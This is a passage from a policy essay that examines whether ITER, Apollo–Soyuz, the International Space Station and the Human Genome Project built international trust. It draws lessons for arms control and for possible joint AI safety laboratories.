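ITER's seven members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe, as host, covers almost half the construction cost and the other six split the rest equally, according to ITER (2026), which comes to about 9% each. The members mainly contribute components instead of money, and Åberg estimates that these in-kind contributions make up 85 to 90% of the project's funding. Negotiators invented a unit of account to value each task, so that differences in wages and exchange rates would not matter and little money would have to cross borders.

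This system appeals to governments because they can spend the money at home and their own companies learn to build a reactor. For the same reason, several members often make the same component. Europe and South Korea both build sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the plasma, and Russia and China make the same kind of magnet coil. Akko Maas, a manager at ITER, told Åberg that any engineer would insist on having the vessel "fabricated by one single entity".

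In 2015 the chair of ITER's council, Robert Iotti, said that late parts and redesigns had caused most of the project's delay (Lucibella, *Can the U.S. Work Well with International Partners?*, 2015). He said members had divided up the work by how much each was paying instead of by who could do it best, and any of them could veto a decision that affected the cost. Iotti thought that reaching unanimity had come to matter more than making the project succeed. A presentation by Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy head, shows that ITER later also had to repair several vessel sections and replace corroded cooling pipes.

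Trust did build up inside the project. In the 1990s Russia was too poor to do its share of the work. Its partners had rules for dealing with a member that fell short, but they worked around the problem instead. Åberg attributes this partly to the fact that the scientists had known each other for a long time and understood what their Russian colleagues could do and why they couldn't do it then. Such patience would be valuable in a safety agreement, where a partner may break a rule because it is unable to comply rather than because it is acting in bad faith. The stakes in the fusion project were much lower, though, because a delay in delivering a Russian magnet didn't put anyone in danger.

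ITER has no single price in euros, because each member builds its parts at its own cost. In October 2025, the EU's auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, an increase of €4.2 billion, according to Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (2026). The previous schedule set the first, largely symbolic plasma for 2025. The current one, Baseline 2024, postpones the start of research to the mid-2030s. Nuclear Engineering International gives 2035 as the date for the first fusion operation with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Work has gone better since the schedule changed. In late November 2026, crews installed the seventh of the nine modules that form the machine's core, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), and the last two should follow by mid-2027.

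### Fusion and the missile treaty

If ITER helped to bring about an arms agreement, it was most likely the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors check. The two leaders who approved the treaty also approved ITER within the same two years.

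| Date | Fusion | Intermediate-range missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–83 | Western powers plan without Moscow | Talks open in 1981; Soviet delegation walks out in 1983 |
| January–March 1985 | No joint project yet | Foreign ministers agree to resume talks, which restart in March |
| November 1985 | Geneva statement supports joint fusion work | Same statement supports an interim missile agreement |
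| October 1986 | Reykjavik summit leads to four-party planning | Leaders come close to a deal, but it fails over missile defence |
| February–March 1987 | Partners choose the name ITER | Gorbachev drops the link to missile defence |
| December 1987 | Design work still to begin | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the treaty |

The two governments agreed in January 1985 to resume the missile talks, before Gorbachev took office and months before Velikhov made his proposal. When the leaders signed the treaty, ITER had only a name and a committee, so American and Soviet engineers had not yet lived and worked together on it the way Reagan hoped they would.

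The negotiators were different people too. Velikhov, Roberts and Newstead worked on fusion, along with Alvin Trivelpiece of the US Department of Energy. Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky led the early missile talks, Maynard Glitman and Alexei Obukhov led the later ones, and the foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, settled the last disputes. Perle's role is hard to reconcile with the view that fusion was the source of the treaty. He opposed the fusion initiative but was a leading author of the "zero option", the American proposal to eliminate the missiles entirely, on which the treaty was based.

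Velikhov is the best evidence on the other side, because he advised Gorbachev on arms as well as fusion. Frank von Hippel, an American physicist, recalls in Scientific American's *We Need Scientific Brainstorming about Shared Global Dangers* that he and other Americans worked with Velikhov and another fusion scientist, Roald Sagdeev, on ways to end the arms race, starting with nuclear tests. Velikhov met von Hippel at the airport in a Princeton tie, a souvenir of his many visits to the fusion laboratory there. These friendships are an example of scientific contacts leading to cooperation on reducing risks, but they came from decades of visits and small exchanges before ITER existed. Velikhov's influence also depended on his access to Gorbachev, and few physicists have such access to their country's leader.

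Velikhov said yes when Petrov asked him whether the thaw had given fusion cooperation its momentum. Harding, Khanna and Orbach (2012), in *Science & Diplomacy*, likewise hold that such projects became conceivable only as the Cold War eased. Fusion cooperation may still have helped relations in turn. William Martin, a White House official at the time, later called it "the only tangible product agreed upon" in Geneva. The two leaders had come to discuss nuclear weapons, and having something to show for their first meeting may have made it easier to meet again. That benefit is modest, and a trade deal might have provided it equally well.

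ITER did lead its members to cooperate on one danger, the misuse of its own technology. Roberts later chaired a working group of the ITER council on export control, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The group's remit covered the project but not the members' arsenals. The United States and Russia both stayed in ITER after the INF Treaty collapsed in August 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

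### Why Russia stayed after 2022

CERN ended its agreement with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, but ITER kept Russia as a full member. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, told Monocle that there had been "no change", although the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences had called for an end to all scientific collaboration with Moscow. ITER's members have no way to expel one another, and Russia makes parts that the reactor needs. Extra paperwork resulting from European sanctions has caused long delays in shipping those parts.

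Russia has continued to supply ITER. Life.ru's *Росатом установил три важнейших элемента реактора ИТЭР во Франции* (2026) reports that Russian engineers finished installing three gyrotron units, which heat the plasma with microwaves, at the French site in June 2026. In December Russian officials said that their country would take several posts in ITER's management, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия займет ряд мест в управленческой структуре международного реактора ИТЭР* (2026). That same week, according to Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026), Bécoulet told a conference in St Petersburg that the project would be impossible without Russia, which makes components that no other country produces. He was speaking to his hosts, but the project does depend on Russia, and European officials are uneasy about that. Euronews' *Europe has cut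 ties with Russia* (2026) describes their dilemma, as the EU now regards fusion as a strategic priority but still relies on Russian technology for its main experiment.

The in-kind system therefore kept the partnership going in a way that CERN's contract with Russia could not. But the members need each other's parts, so their continued participation is poor evidence that they trust each other. The partnership has also not visibly led to cooperation on anything else. Since 2022, Russia and the EU have kept exchanging reactor parts while the EU has sanctioned Russia and armed Ukraine, and neither side has said that ITER helped bring about a warning system, an inspection or a limit on weapons.

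## Apollo–Soyuz and the International Space Station

In 1993 the United States offered Russia money and a place in the International Space Station project, while insisting that Russia stop selling certain missile technology. CERN's founders, by contrast, kept weapons out of the laboratory's business, and ITER's proliferation rules cover only the project's own technology. The station is therefore the best case for seeing whether a government can deliberately use a megaproject to reduce a danger. The United States had already tried working with the Soviet Union in orbit in the 1970s, on Apollo–Soyuz, without any such condition.

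### Docking as equals

The Soviet Union accepted an American proposal for a common docking mechanism in 1970. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), a study for the US Congress, gives two possible reasons: Soviet engineers may have wanted help after failed dockings in 1968 and 1969, or the leadership may have wanted the prestige. Soviet writers attributed the decision to improved political relations. Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed an agreement on space in Moscow on 24 May 1972. Two days later, at the same summit, Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first limits on strategic arms, more than three years before any joint flight.

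In earlier docking gear, a probe on one ship entered a cone on the other. Two ships with probes could not dock, which ruled out rescuing each other's crews, and one country would have had to take the passive role. NASA's official history, *The Partnership*, describes how American engineers built a prototype with matching rings, guide fingers and shock absorbers on both ships, so that either half could be active or passive. When they took the idea to Moscow, they found that the Soviet engineer Vladimir Syromyatnikov was already working on a version with three guides instead of four. The teams settled on three. Each country then built its own half, with its own kind of shock absorber, and only the surfaces that touched had to match.

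Management was equally symmetrical. An American manager said that working with the Soviet specialists was much like working with a new contractor, but *The Partnership* notes that neither team could tell the other how to do its work, so they had to negotiate the engineering.

Apollo and Soyuz docked on 17 July 1975. Over two days, three astronauts and two cosmonauts visited each other's ships and carried out five experiments. The flight cost the United States at least $214 million, and critics called it a "costly space circus". Supporters thought the flight had made the Soviet space programme more open.

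The political side of the partnership did not last. In 1977 the two governments renewed the agreement for five years and began planning to fly an American shuttle to a Soviet Salyut station in 1981. The Carter administration gradually dropped the plan as relations worsened over human rights, and the invasion of Afghanistan ended any remaining chance of reviving it. After Poland's communist government declared martial law, Ronald Reagan let the agreement expire in 1982. France, which had worked with the Soviet space programme since 1966, continued because French officials thought that stopping in protest would do more harm than good.

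Some practical results outlasted détente. According to Hackaday's *The Apollo Soyuz Legacy Lives On Fifty Years Later* (2025), the docking design is still in use, and the flight led directly to the shuttle's visits to the Russian station Mir in the 1990s. "Directly" overstates the link, since twenty years and the collapse of the Soviet Union came in between. Another result was a rescue system that the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and France agreed to create in 1979, using satellites to pick up distress beacons from ships and aircraft. The Soviet Union launched the first of these satellites in June 1982, weeks after the space agreement lapsed, and by September the system had helped rescuers find a crashed plane in Canada. The countries did cooperate on safety, but not against a danger that the superpowers posed to each other.

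The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that space cooperation had affected foreign policy in any far-reaching way, though it noted that many people thought this could change. Its director, John Gibbons, became Bill Clinton's science adviser in 1993 and was soon defending a space project that was supposed to have far-reaching effects on foreign policy.

### The 1993 bargain

In June 1993 the American space station survived a vote in the House of Representatives by 216 to 215. Russia had a working station and long experience of keeping people in orbit, but hardly any money. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) traces how the two programmes merged. Russian space officials suggested the merger, and the White House took up the idea before Clinton's summit with Boris Yeltsin in Vancouver in April 1993 because it wanted a dramatic gesture of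 support for Yeltsin. Roald Sagdeev, the fusion scientist who had worked with Americans on nuclear tests in the 1980s and had since moved to the University of Maryland, was one of the most influential advocates of closer space cooperation.

A Russian contract with India stood in the way. The Russian trading company Glavkosmos had agreed to sell India's space agency two rocket engines and the technology to make more. American officials said this violated the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among governments to restrict exports of missiles and parts that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Russia had not joined the regime, and it argued that the engines were no use for weapons. That was reasonable, because they burned extremely cold fuel, which boils away and is hard to keep ready in a missile. The United States had nonetheless imposed sanctions on Glavkosmos and the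 Indian agency in 1992.

At Vancouver, Yeltsin reportedly offered to cancel the contract if the Americans made up the lost income. They replied that a share in the station and access to the commercial launch market were incentive enough. Russia badly wanted that access, and the United States could deny it because most commercial satellites contained American parts that needed an export licence. When talks stalled, the United States threatened sanctions against more Russian organisations.

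On 15 July Russia agreed to follow the missile-export rules, delivering the engines but withholding the technology. The next day, NASA and the Russian space agency signed an agreement to study a larger Russian role in the station. On 2 September Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed agreements on missile exports, commercial launches and human space flight at a single ceremony. The United States also promised $400 million for Russian services early in the project. *The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the International Space Station* (Squassoni and Smith, 2005) gives the same figure for the potential value of the Indian deal to Russia. Russia accepted the formal invitation to join the station that December and became a full member of the missile-export regime in 1995.

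This is much better evidence of carry-over than anything from CERN or ITER. The same commission handled the station and the missile rules, the dates fit, and Gibbons told Congress that the negotiations had produced Russia's commitment. India did not successfully fly a comparable engine of its own until 2014. But the deal depended on money, market access and the threat of sanctions, and nobody can say how much the station contributed on its own. The deal also required little trust, since Washington could see whether Russia had cancelled the contract. And Russia in 1993 was hardly a rival, since its government was poor and wanted to join the West.

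### Work for rocket engineers

American officials also hoped that the station would keep Russian engineers from selling their skills abroad. As the Soviet Union collapsed, intelligence agencies warned that governments trying to build nuclear weapons or missiles might hire Soviet specialists. The two Russian companies with the most to gain from the station, Energia and Khrunichev, also made military spacecraft and missile parts. Paying them for civilian work would give their staff a reason to stay in Russia and their managers a reason to obey export rules.

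In *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995), the Office of Technology Assessment put NASA's purchases from Russia for 1994–97 at nearly $650 million, by far the largest transfer of American public money to Russia. Squassoni and Smith put the total for 1994–98 at about $800 million.

In December 2000 Logsdon and Millar brought together specialists on Russia and security to judge the results. Several thought the plan had worked within the space industry. Among the Russian space agency's 104 facilities, most of those that exported had an export-control department or specially trained staff, and the agency had turned down a contract with Taiwan. One participant said that hardly any major contractor on the station had been publicly implicated in serious export violations, and partly credited Western contracts. Another said that firms without such contracts were turning to riskier customers.

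Others were unconvinced. One argued that the station could employ only a small part of the rocket industry, and that the basic technology of ballistic missiles was fifty years old and widely available. Another suspected that Russian officials had exaggerated the danger of a brain drain to attract dollars. There was also a risk that American money would sustain a workforce that still built weapons.

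Logsdon and Millar found a significant effect on the Russian space sector and a much smaller one on Russian foreign policy, which they summarized as "The broader the context, the less the impact." The evidence was weak, and they noted that nobody had seriously tried to measure the effects. NASA paid for the exercise, although it left the editors free to reach their own conclusions, and at least one participant, Rose Gottemoeller, had helped design the policy in the White House.

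### The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the need for Soyuz

While NASA was paying the Russian space industry, other Russians were helping Iran's missile programme. Reports from 1996 onwards described Russian training, guidance technology, materials and engine know-how going to Iran. In early 1998 the director of Central Intelligence told the Senate that the programme was further along than expected because of Russian help. Iran tested its medium-range Shahab-3 missile that summer.

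Congress responded by unanimously passing the *Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000*. Section 6 barred new payments to Russia for the station unless the president confirmed that Russia's policy was to oppose the spread of weapons of mass destruction and missiles to Iran, that its government had shown a sustained commitment to preventing such transfers, and that neither its space agency nor any entity under it had made any for at least a year. The law made exceptions for emergencies that threatened the crew's lives and for work on the Russian module that housed them.

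Squassoni and Smith quote James Sensenbrenner, chairman of the House Science Committee, as saying that the section was there because bodies under the Russian space agency had been violating the missile rules. That does not necessarily contradict the more favourable verdict of Logsdon and Millar's experts, since only some of the agency's facilities worked on the station. But the good behaviour may have been limited to those facilities.

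The act's supporters pointed out that Yuri Koptev, then head of the Russian space agency, had introduced significant security controls at many of its organisations. Critics replied that the defence and atomic energy ministries were behind other transfers to Iran and had no station money to lose, so the act would penalise Koptev's agency for behaviour it could not control. According to the CIA, Russian organisations were still supplying missile goods and know-how to Iran in 2003. The Shahab-3 progressed more slowly than analysts had feared in 1998, but nobody has shown that the act was the reason.

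Meanwhile, NASA was becoming more dependent on Russia. A 1996 agreement required Russia to provide NASA with crew transport and lifeboat services on 11 Soyuz spacecraft. The last of these was due to return to Earth in April 2006, and after that Russia could sell the seats to anyone. NASA had cancelled its own lifeboat to save money. It grounded the shuttle fleet for more than two years after *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, and George W. Bush decided in 2004 to retire the shuttles by 2010. Without a change in the law, American astronauts could have visited the station only while a shuttle was docked there.

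A Congressional Research Service summary called this "a classic policy dilemma". Congress resolved it in favour of access to the station. The *Iran Nonproliferation Amendments Act of 2005* allowed payments until 2012, although the bill's findings cited the CIA's report that Russian organisations were still supplying missile-related goods. Congress tried to compensate by extending the act's penalties to trade with Syria.

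NASA soon needed the exception extended, because a Soyuz takes three years to build. Russia invaded Georgia in August 2008, while Congress was considering NASA's request, and some members questioned whether to grant it. Bush signed the extension on 30 September, allowing payments until July 2016. Neither Bush nor Clinton had ever certified that Russia met the three conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (2008).

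The balance of power in the partnership had changed. In 1993 the United States could have built a station without Russia, though more slowly and at greater cost, while Russia needed the income. By 2005 stopping payments would have ended long stays by American astronauts on a station that the United States had largely paid for. Russia would have lost a customer but could have looked for others. The threat to stop payments was no longer credible, because doing so would have hurt NASA more than it hurt the organisations helping Iran.

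In 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment warned against relying on Russia for parts without which the station could not be finished. By 2020, NASA was paying about $90 million for a seat on a Soyuz. It regained an alternative that year, when SpaceX began flying astronauts to the station. Dependence would cause the same difficulty in a joint AI laboratory. Sastry and colleagues suggest that members could threaten to withhold investment, but they could do so only while they could manage without the laboratory.

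### Why neither side left

The station's two main partners, the United States and Russia, depend on each other every day, whereas ITER's reactor can use a member's parts without further help from the maker once they are delivered. The American segment supplies most of the station's electricity and normally controls its orientation with large gyroscopes. Russian engines, including those of docked cargo ships, take over when the gyroscopes reach their limits. They have also provided most of the boosts needed to offset atmospheric drag, which lowers the station's orbit. American cargo ships have begun to share that task, but for most of the station's life neither country could have run it alone for long.

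This arrangement outlasted two crises. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station. Dmitry Rogozin, the Russian deputy prime minister in charge of the space industry, suggested that Americans try reaching it with a trampoline, but Soyuz kept carrying them. On the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Rogozin, by then head of the space agency Roscosmos, asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. That July his successor said that Russia would leave the project after 2024, but it stayed.

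In the same month the two agencies agreed to swap seats without payment. Americans fly on Soyuz and Russians on American capsules, so that each segment has someone trained to run it even if one country has to ground its spacecraft. Their cooperation on safety was tested in December 2022, when a Soyuz at the station lost its coolant, leaving the American Frank Rubio and two Russians without a reliable way home. Engineers moved Rubio's seat liner to a SpaceX capsule so that he could leave in an emergency before Russia sent a replacement ship.

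In July 2026 the two countries agreed to keep the station running through 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, who was in Kazakhstan for a Soyuz launch, said the talks had also touched on common technical standards for future stations. Russian officials described a joint plan to wind down flights in late 2030. But air leaks aboard the ageing station had recently strained relations between the agencies.

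NASA and Roscosmos continue to swap seats on flights to the station. The cosmonaut Sergey Teteryatnikov is a member of NASA's Crew-13 mission (Sputnik, *Russian Cosmonaut Highlights Strong Russia-US Cooperation in Space Exploration*, 2026). In August NASA's station manager talked about extending the arrangement by a year or 18 months (Ревтов, *NASA и «Роскосмос» могут продлить соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС*, 2026), and by November NASA had confirmed an extension to 2030 (Галкин, *Соглашение с Роскосмосом о перекрестных полетах на МКС продлено до 2030 года*, 2026). Russia was also discussing with its partners whether to keep the station operating until 2032 (Москва 24, *Россия обсуждает с партнерами продление работы МКС до 2032 года*, 2026).

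The American Academy of Arts and Sciences warns that projects are harder to manage and sustain when their main purpose is political, and it lists the station and ITER among projects with political motives. Both have lasted nonetheless. The partners' physical dependence on each other has probably done more than goodwill to keep the station going.

### Debris and the end of New START

On 15 November 2021 Russia fired a missile from the ground at one of its own dead satellites, Kosmos 1408. The impact produced more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The seven people on the station, two of them Russian, took shelter in their capsules in case debris hit the station. In June 2022 a docked Russian cargo ship fired its engines to move the station out of the way of a piece of the debris. Pyotr Dubrov, one of the cosmonauts who took shelter in 2021, returned to the station in July 2026.

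After more than twenty years of joint crews, Russia's military carried out an anti-satellite test that endangered its own cosmonauts as well as its partners' astronauts. The Russian space agency may not have known about the test beforehand. If it didn't, even complete trust between the two countries' space agencies would not have made the test less likely, because the people who ordered it were not part of that relationship. The United States renounced such tests in April 2022. That December, the United Nations General Assembly called on other states to do the same. Russia and China voted against the resolution.

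Nuclear arms control fared worse. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed inspectors to check. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, leaving no treaty limit on the two countries' strategic nuclear weapons. Five months later, the two governments extended the station's operation, and they were still working out which cosmonaut would ride in which capsule.

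Gottemoeller is a personal link between the station and New START, having helped develop the 1993 space initiatives and later led the American team that negotiated the treaty. But she was a nuclear security specialist who worked on space for a time, so her career is better evidence that arms-control concerns shaped the station than that the station shaped arms control.

In 2000, one of Logsdon and Millar's experts predicted that "When the going gets tough, the influence of particular programs will be minimal." That forecast has held up better than another expert's description of space cooperation as a cushion when other areas were failing. Still, relations might have been worse without the station, and Isaacman did meet a senior Russian minister on his trip.

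### China's separate station

The United States has treated China differently. The Congressional Research Service (2000) described how linking space cooperation to missile-export rules had helped produce agreements with Russia but complicated relations with China. Since 2011 Congress has gone further with the Wolf Amendment, a clause in NASA's annual funding law. It bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese companies unless Congress specifically authorises it, or NASA certifies in advance that the work will not transfer sensitive technology or involve officials implicated in human rights abuses. The clause still allows multilateral meetings, but it makes Chinese membership of the station practically impossible.

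Exclusion from the International Space Station did not stop China from building its own station. Its crewed spacecraft, Shenzhou, drew on the design of Soyuz, and one of Logsdon and Millar's experts complained that the United States had barely noticed the transfer of technology from Russia. China launched the first module of its Tiangong station in April 2021 and completed the basic structure in late 2022. In 2025 it agreed to train astronauts from Pakistan to fly there. The United States has no share in Tiangong, so it has nothing to withdraw to influence Chinese behaviour. But Russia's record since 2014 gives little reason to think that admitting China to the International Space Station would have made China's military more restrained.

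The United States and China have cooperated on some risks in space anyway. In 2021 NASA and the Chinese space agency exchanged data on the orbits of their spacecraft around Mars to avoid collisions. In October 2025 a NASA official, Alvin Drew, said that the Chinese agency had for the first time warned NASA of a possible collision between their satellites and had offered to move its own. The two agencies managed this without ever having built a spacecraft together, because each could have lost satellites in a collision.

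## The Human Genome Project

China joined the Human Genome Project, though it had no part in the International Space Station. The project ran from 1990 to 2003 and produced the first reference sequence of human DNA, about three billion chemical letters long. Each country's funders paid mainly for their own laboratories. The partners pooled their results but did not share a machine like CERN's accelerators or ITER's reactor.

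### Twenty centres in six countries

The sequencing consortium consisted of 20 institutions in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China, which divided the chromosomes among themselves, according to yourgenome's *Who was involved in the Human Genome Project?* The shares were very unequal. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history of the project's data-sharing rules, notes that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for 90% of the human sequencing. Four American centres and one British one sequenced most of the genome.

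Most of the United States' partners (Britain, France, Germany and Japan) had defence treaties with it, so their cooperation shows little about how rivals behave. China, the exception, joined in 1999. Its relations with the United States were bad that year, after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in May, so a political thaw doesn't explain its entry.

But China sequenced only about 1% of the genome, or 30 million bases on chromosome 3. BGI (2025), the sequencing organisation that did much of this work, says its founders set it up in 1999 specifically for the project. The Chinese teams had to complete 500,000 successful sequencing reactions between October 1999 and March 2000, and BGI recalls starting in a poorly refurbished laboratory. The other five countries could have finished without China, so membership gave it no leverage.

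### What the Bermuda Principles required

In February 1996 about 50 scientists and administrators met at a hotel in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome. Geneticists normally released data when they published a paper, and since 1992 the project's American funders had allowed researchers six months to release theirs. John Sulston, who ran the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St Louis wanted daily release. They had worked together on the DNA of a nematode worm, and rapid sharing had helped worm laboratories catch errors and avoid duplicating work.

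Participants at the meeting agreed that large centres should post every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 bases on their own websites, preferably daily, and send finished sequence to the public databases immediately. They also opposed patents on raw sequence of unknown function. A year later they raised the posting threshold to 2,000 bases.

Anyone could check whether a centre was complying. A public online index showed which part of the genome each centre had claimed, and the databases showed what it had delivered. From 1997, a centre could claim at most about three times as much as it had released the year before. The centres also agreed to check each other's work against a standard of 99.99% accuracy by exchanging raw data and reassembling it. Elbert Branscomb, who ran the US Department of Energy's sequencing institute, called the pressure on centres that fell behind "punishment by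 public humiliation".

Governments that resisted daily data release also faced direct pressure. Germany's research ministry had promised a group of eight drug and chemical companies three months' privileged access to its scientists' data. In March 1997 two senior American officials wrote to warn the ministry that on those terms Germany was not really taking part in the project. André Rosenthal, a leading German sequencer, threatened to refuse a grant worth about $12 million. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted the human sequencing laboratories from this arrangement. In March 1998 Ken-ichi Matsubara, a leader of Japan's genome programme, received a similar letter complaining of delays at the country's funding agency. The agency gave way through an unwritten understanding with its scientists. China's funders had to accept daily release before the country could join.

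In 1997, some centres were still releasing data only once a quarter, and Maxson Jones and colleagues call the daily standard partly aspirational. Even so, without a treaty, scientists persuaded several governments to set aside their commercial policies, which is more than CERN or ITER attempted.

This would be hard to repeat with AI safety. The Bermuda rule required centres to publish data, so gaps in the public database were easy to see. A limit on dangerous AI work would require proof that a laboratory is not doing something, which no public database can provide. The threat of exclusion was also credible only because the Americans and British could manage without Germany or Japan, whereas NASA could not manage without Soyuz.

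### The race with Celera

In May 1998 Craig Venter, a former NIH scientist, announced that a new company, later named Celera, would sequence the human genome sooner and far more cheaply than the public project. The public centres first mapped the chromosomes and then sequenced them piece by piece. Venter planned to skip the maps, break the whole genome into fragments and have computers reassemble them by matching their overlaps. Celera would release data quarterly, sell subscriptions to its database and patent a limited number of genes.

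Some Americans called for an end to federal funding. At a hearing in the House of Representatives that June, Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the project, defended it partly by pointing out that it released its data daily, while Celera's promise to share its data was not binding. The project survived, but it had to speed up. Its leaders moved the finishing date from 2005 to 2003, promised a rough draft by 2001 and concentrated the work in the five largest centres. The two sides agreed to call the race a tie, and Bill Clinton celebrated the first draft at the White House on 26 June 2000.

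Competition therefore made the project faster but concentrated it further in two allied countries. It also strengthened the Bermuda Principles. Waterston doubted that the principles would have had the same impact without Celera, which suggests that some of the effect an advocate of joint science might credit to trust came from having a common competitor. The economist Heidi Williams later found that scientists cited genes released under the principles 20–30% more than genes that Celera had first kept behind its paywall.

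### The ethics budget and the 2015 summit

The American project reserved 3% of its budget, rising to 5% from 1992, for research on ethical, legal and social questions, such as whether an employer or insurer may use someone's genetic test results. At the planned budget of about $200 million a year, 5% is $10 million. This research informed a 2008 American law against genetic discrimination in employment and health insurance. A joint AI laboratory could reserve a share of its budget for safety in the same way. But the American money paid for studies, and the researchers who wrote them had no power to stop an experiment, at home or abroad.

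If the genome project led to cooperation on a danger, the most likely example is the international summit on human gene editing, held in Washington on 1–3 December 2015. CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen place, had made it cheap to alter the genes of an embryo, and a child born from that embryo could pass the changes on to its descendants. In April 2015 a Chinese team reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Britain's Royal Society and the American academies of sciences and of medicine jointly convened the summit. The Chinese academy's president, Chunli Bai, said its scientists had already coordinated with government agencies on regulating the technique (Royal Society, 2015).

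At least two of the twelve planning committee members had helped with the genome project. Eric Lander had led one of its five main centres. The meeting's programme, the National Academies' *International Summit on Human Gene Editing* (2015), also lists him as a speaker. Paul Berg had chaired a workshop for Congress in 1987, when the project was still an idea. There were also institutional links, since the research arm of the American academy of sciences had recommended the project in 1988 and the Chinese academy had helped to fund China's share.

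However, the summit grew more directly out of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), which Berg and the committee's chairman, David Baltimore, had helped to organise. In January 2015 both men attended a small meeting in California on editing embryos, called by Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing. Doudna then joined them on the summit committee. The committee's closing statement, published in Issues in Science and Technology's *On Human Gene Editing*, cites recombinant DNA and embryonic stem cells as earlier examples of scientists confronting such issues, and does not mention the genome project. The two Chinese members, Duanqing Pei and Qi Zhou, were known for work on stem cells and reproduction rather than sequencing. The genome project gave some of the organisers contacts and standing, but the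 summit would probably have happened without it.

The committee concluded that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with births from edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. It left regulation to each country and asked the four academies to set up a continuing forum. It did not propose inspections or penalties.

### The births of 2018

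The second summit took place in Hong Kong in November 2018. The Royal Society's *Program committee named for the Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2018) lists the Academy of Sciences of Hong Kong among the hosts, but not the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Just before the summit opened, news broke that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen who had trained in the United States, had edited embryos to make them resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born from them. A third child was born in 2019.

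Several American scientists, some of them He's friends or former teachers, later said that He had told them about his plans or about the pregnancy. Some had tried to talk him out of it, but none raised a public alarm, and no warning reached the authorities in time. This counts against the theory that scientists' friendships provide early warning of danger.

The summit may still have been useful despite the births. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. China was enforcing something close to the standard the committee had set in 2015, though through its own law and only after the births.

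No treaty on heritable genome editing binds the main scientific powers. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine forbids it, but the United States, Britain and China have never joined. The summits have continued, with a third in London in 2023. In 2021 a World Health Organization committee made non-binding proposals for better registration of experiments and a way for whistleblowers to report illegal ones. This was an easy case, because neither the American nor the Chinese government wanted edited babies or stood to lose an advantage over the other by banning them.

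### Genetic data as a security matter

The reference sequence came from a small number of anonymous donors and mostly shows what all people have in common. A database of many individual genomes shows how people differ, so it can help companies find drugs or police identify a suspect through a cousin's DNA. Governments have increasingly treated such databases as strategic assets.

In June 1998, before it joined the project, China issued interim rules requiring official permission to send human genetic material and related data abroad. In 1999 it agreed to publish its 1% of the reference sequence daily, but kept its controls on other genetic data. Regulations in 2019 barred foreign organisations from collecting or storing Chinese genetic samples in China, and since 2023 the government has required a security review before anyone sends the genomes of more than 500 people abroad. In 2018 the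 science ministry disclosed that in 2015 it had penalised a BGI company for sending genetic data abroad over the internet without permission during a joint study with Oxford University.

The United States followed in April 2025, when the NIH cut off institutions in China and five other countries from its controlled databases of individual patients' and volunteers' data. The same month, a Justice Department rule took effect that bars most deals giving Chinese companies access to the genomes of more than 100 Americans. Anyone can still download the reference sequence for free.

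American policy towards BGI has changed even more. In 2013 the company bought Complete Genomics, a Californian sequencing firm, with the US government's approval. Ten years later the Commerce Department put three BGI units on a trade blacklist, citing "a significant risk of diversion to China's military programs", according to Fineline Cube's *BGI Group Subsidiaries Added to US Trade Blacklist by Commerce Department*. In December 2025 Donald Trump signed the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal purchases from and grants to "biotechnology companies of concern". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) traces the act to fears in Congress that China could use genomic data to take the lead in biotechnology. The act names no companies, but another law firm, Latham & Watkins, explains that it covers any biotechnology company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

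In June 2026 that list included BGI, seven of its affiliates and the equipment maker MGI, according to Goodwin (2026). Greenberg Traurig reports that the Pentagon also added Complete Genomics. On 28 October, the Department of Homeland Security announced a ban on imports from BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI unless importers can prove that no forced labour was involved. Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026) adds the accusation that the companies help the authorities in Xinjiang monitor ethnic minorities with genetic data.

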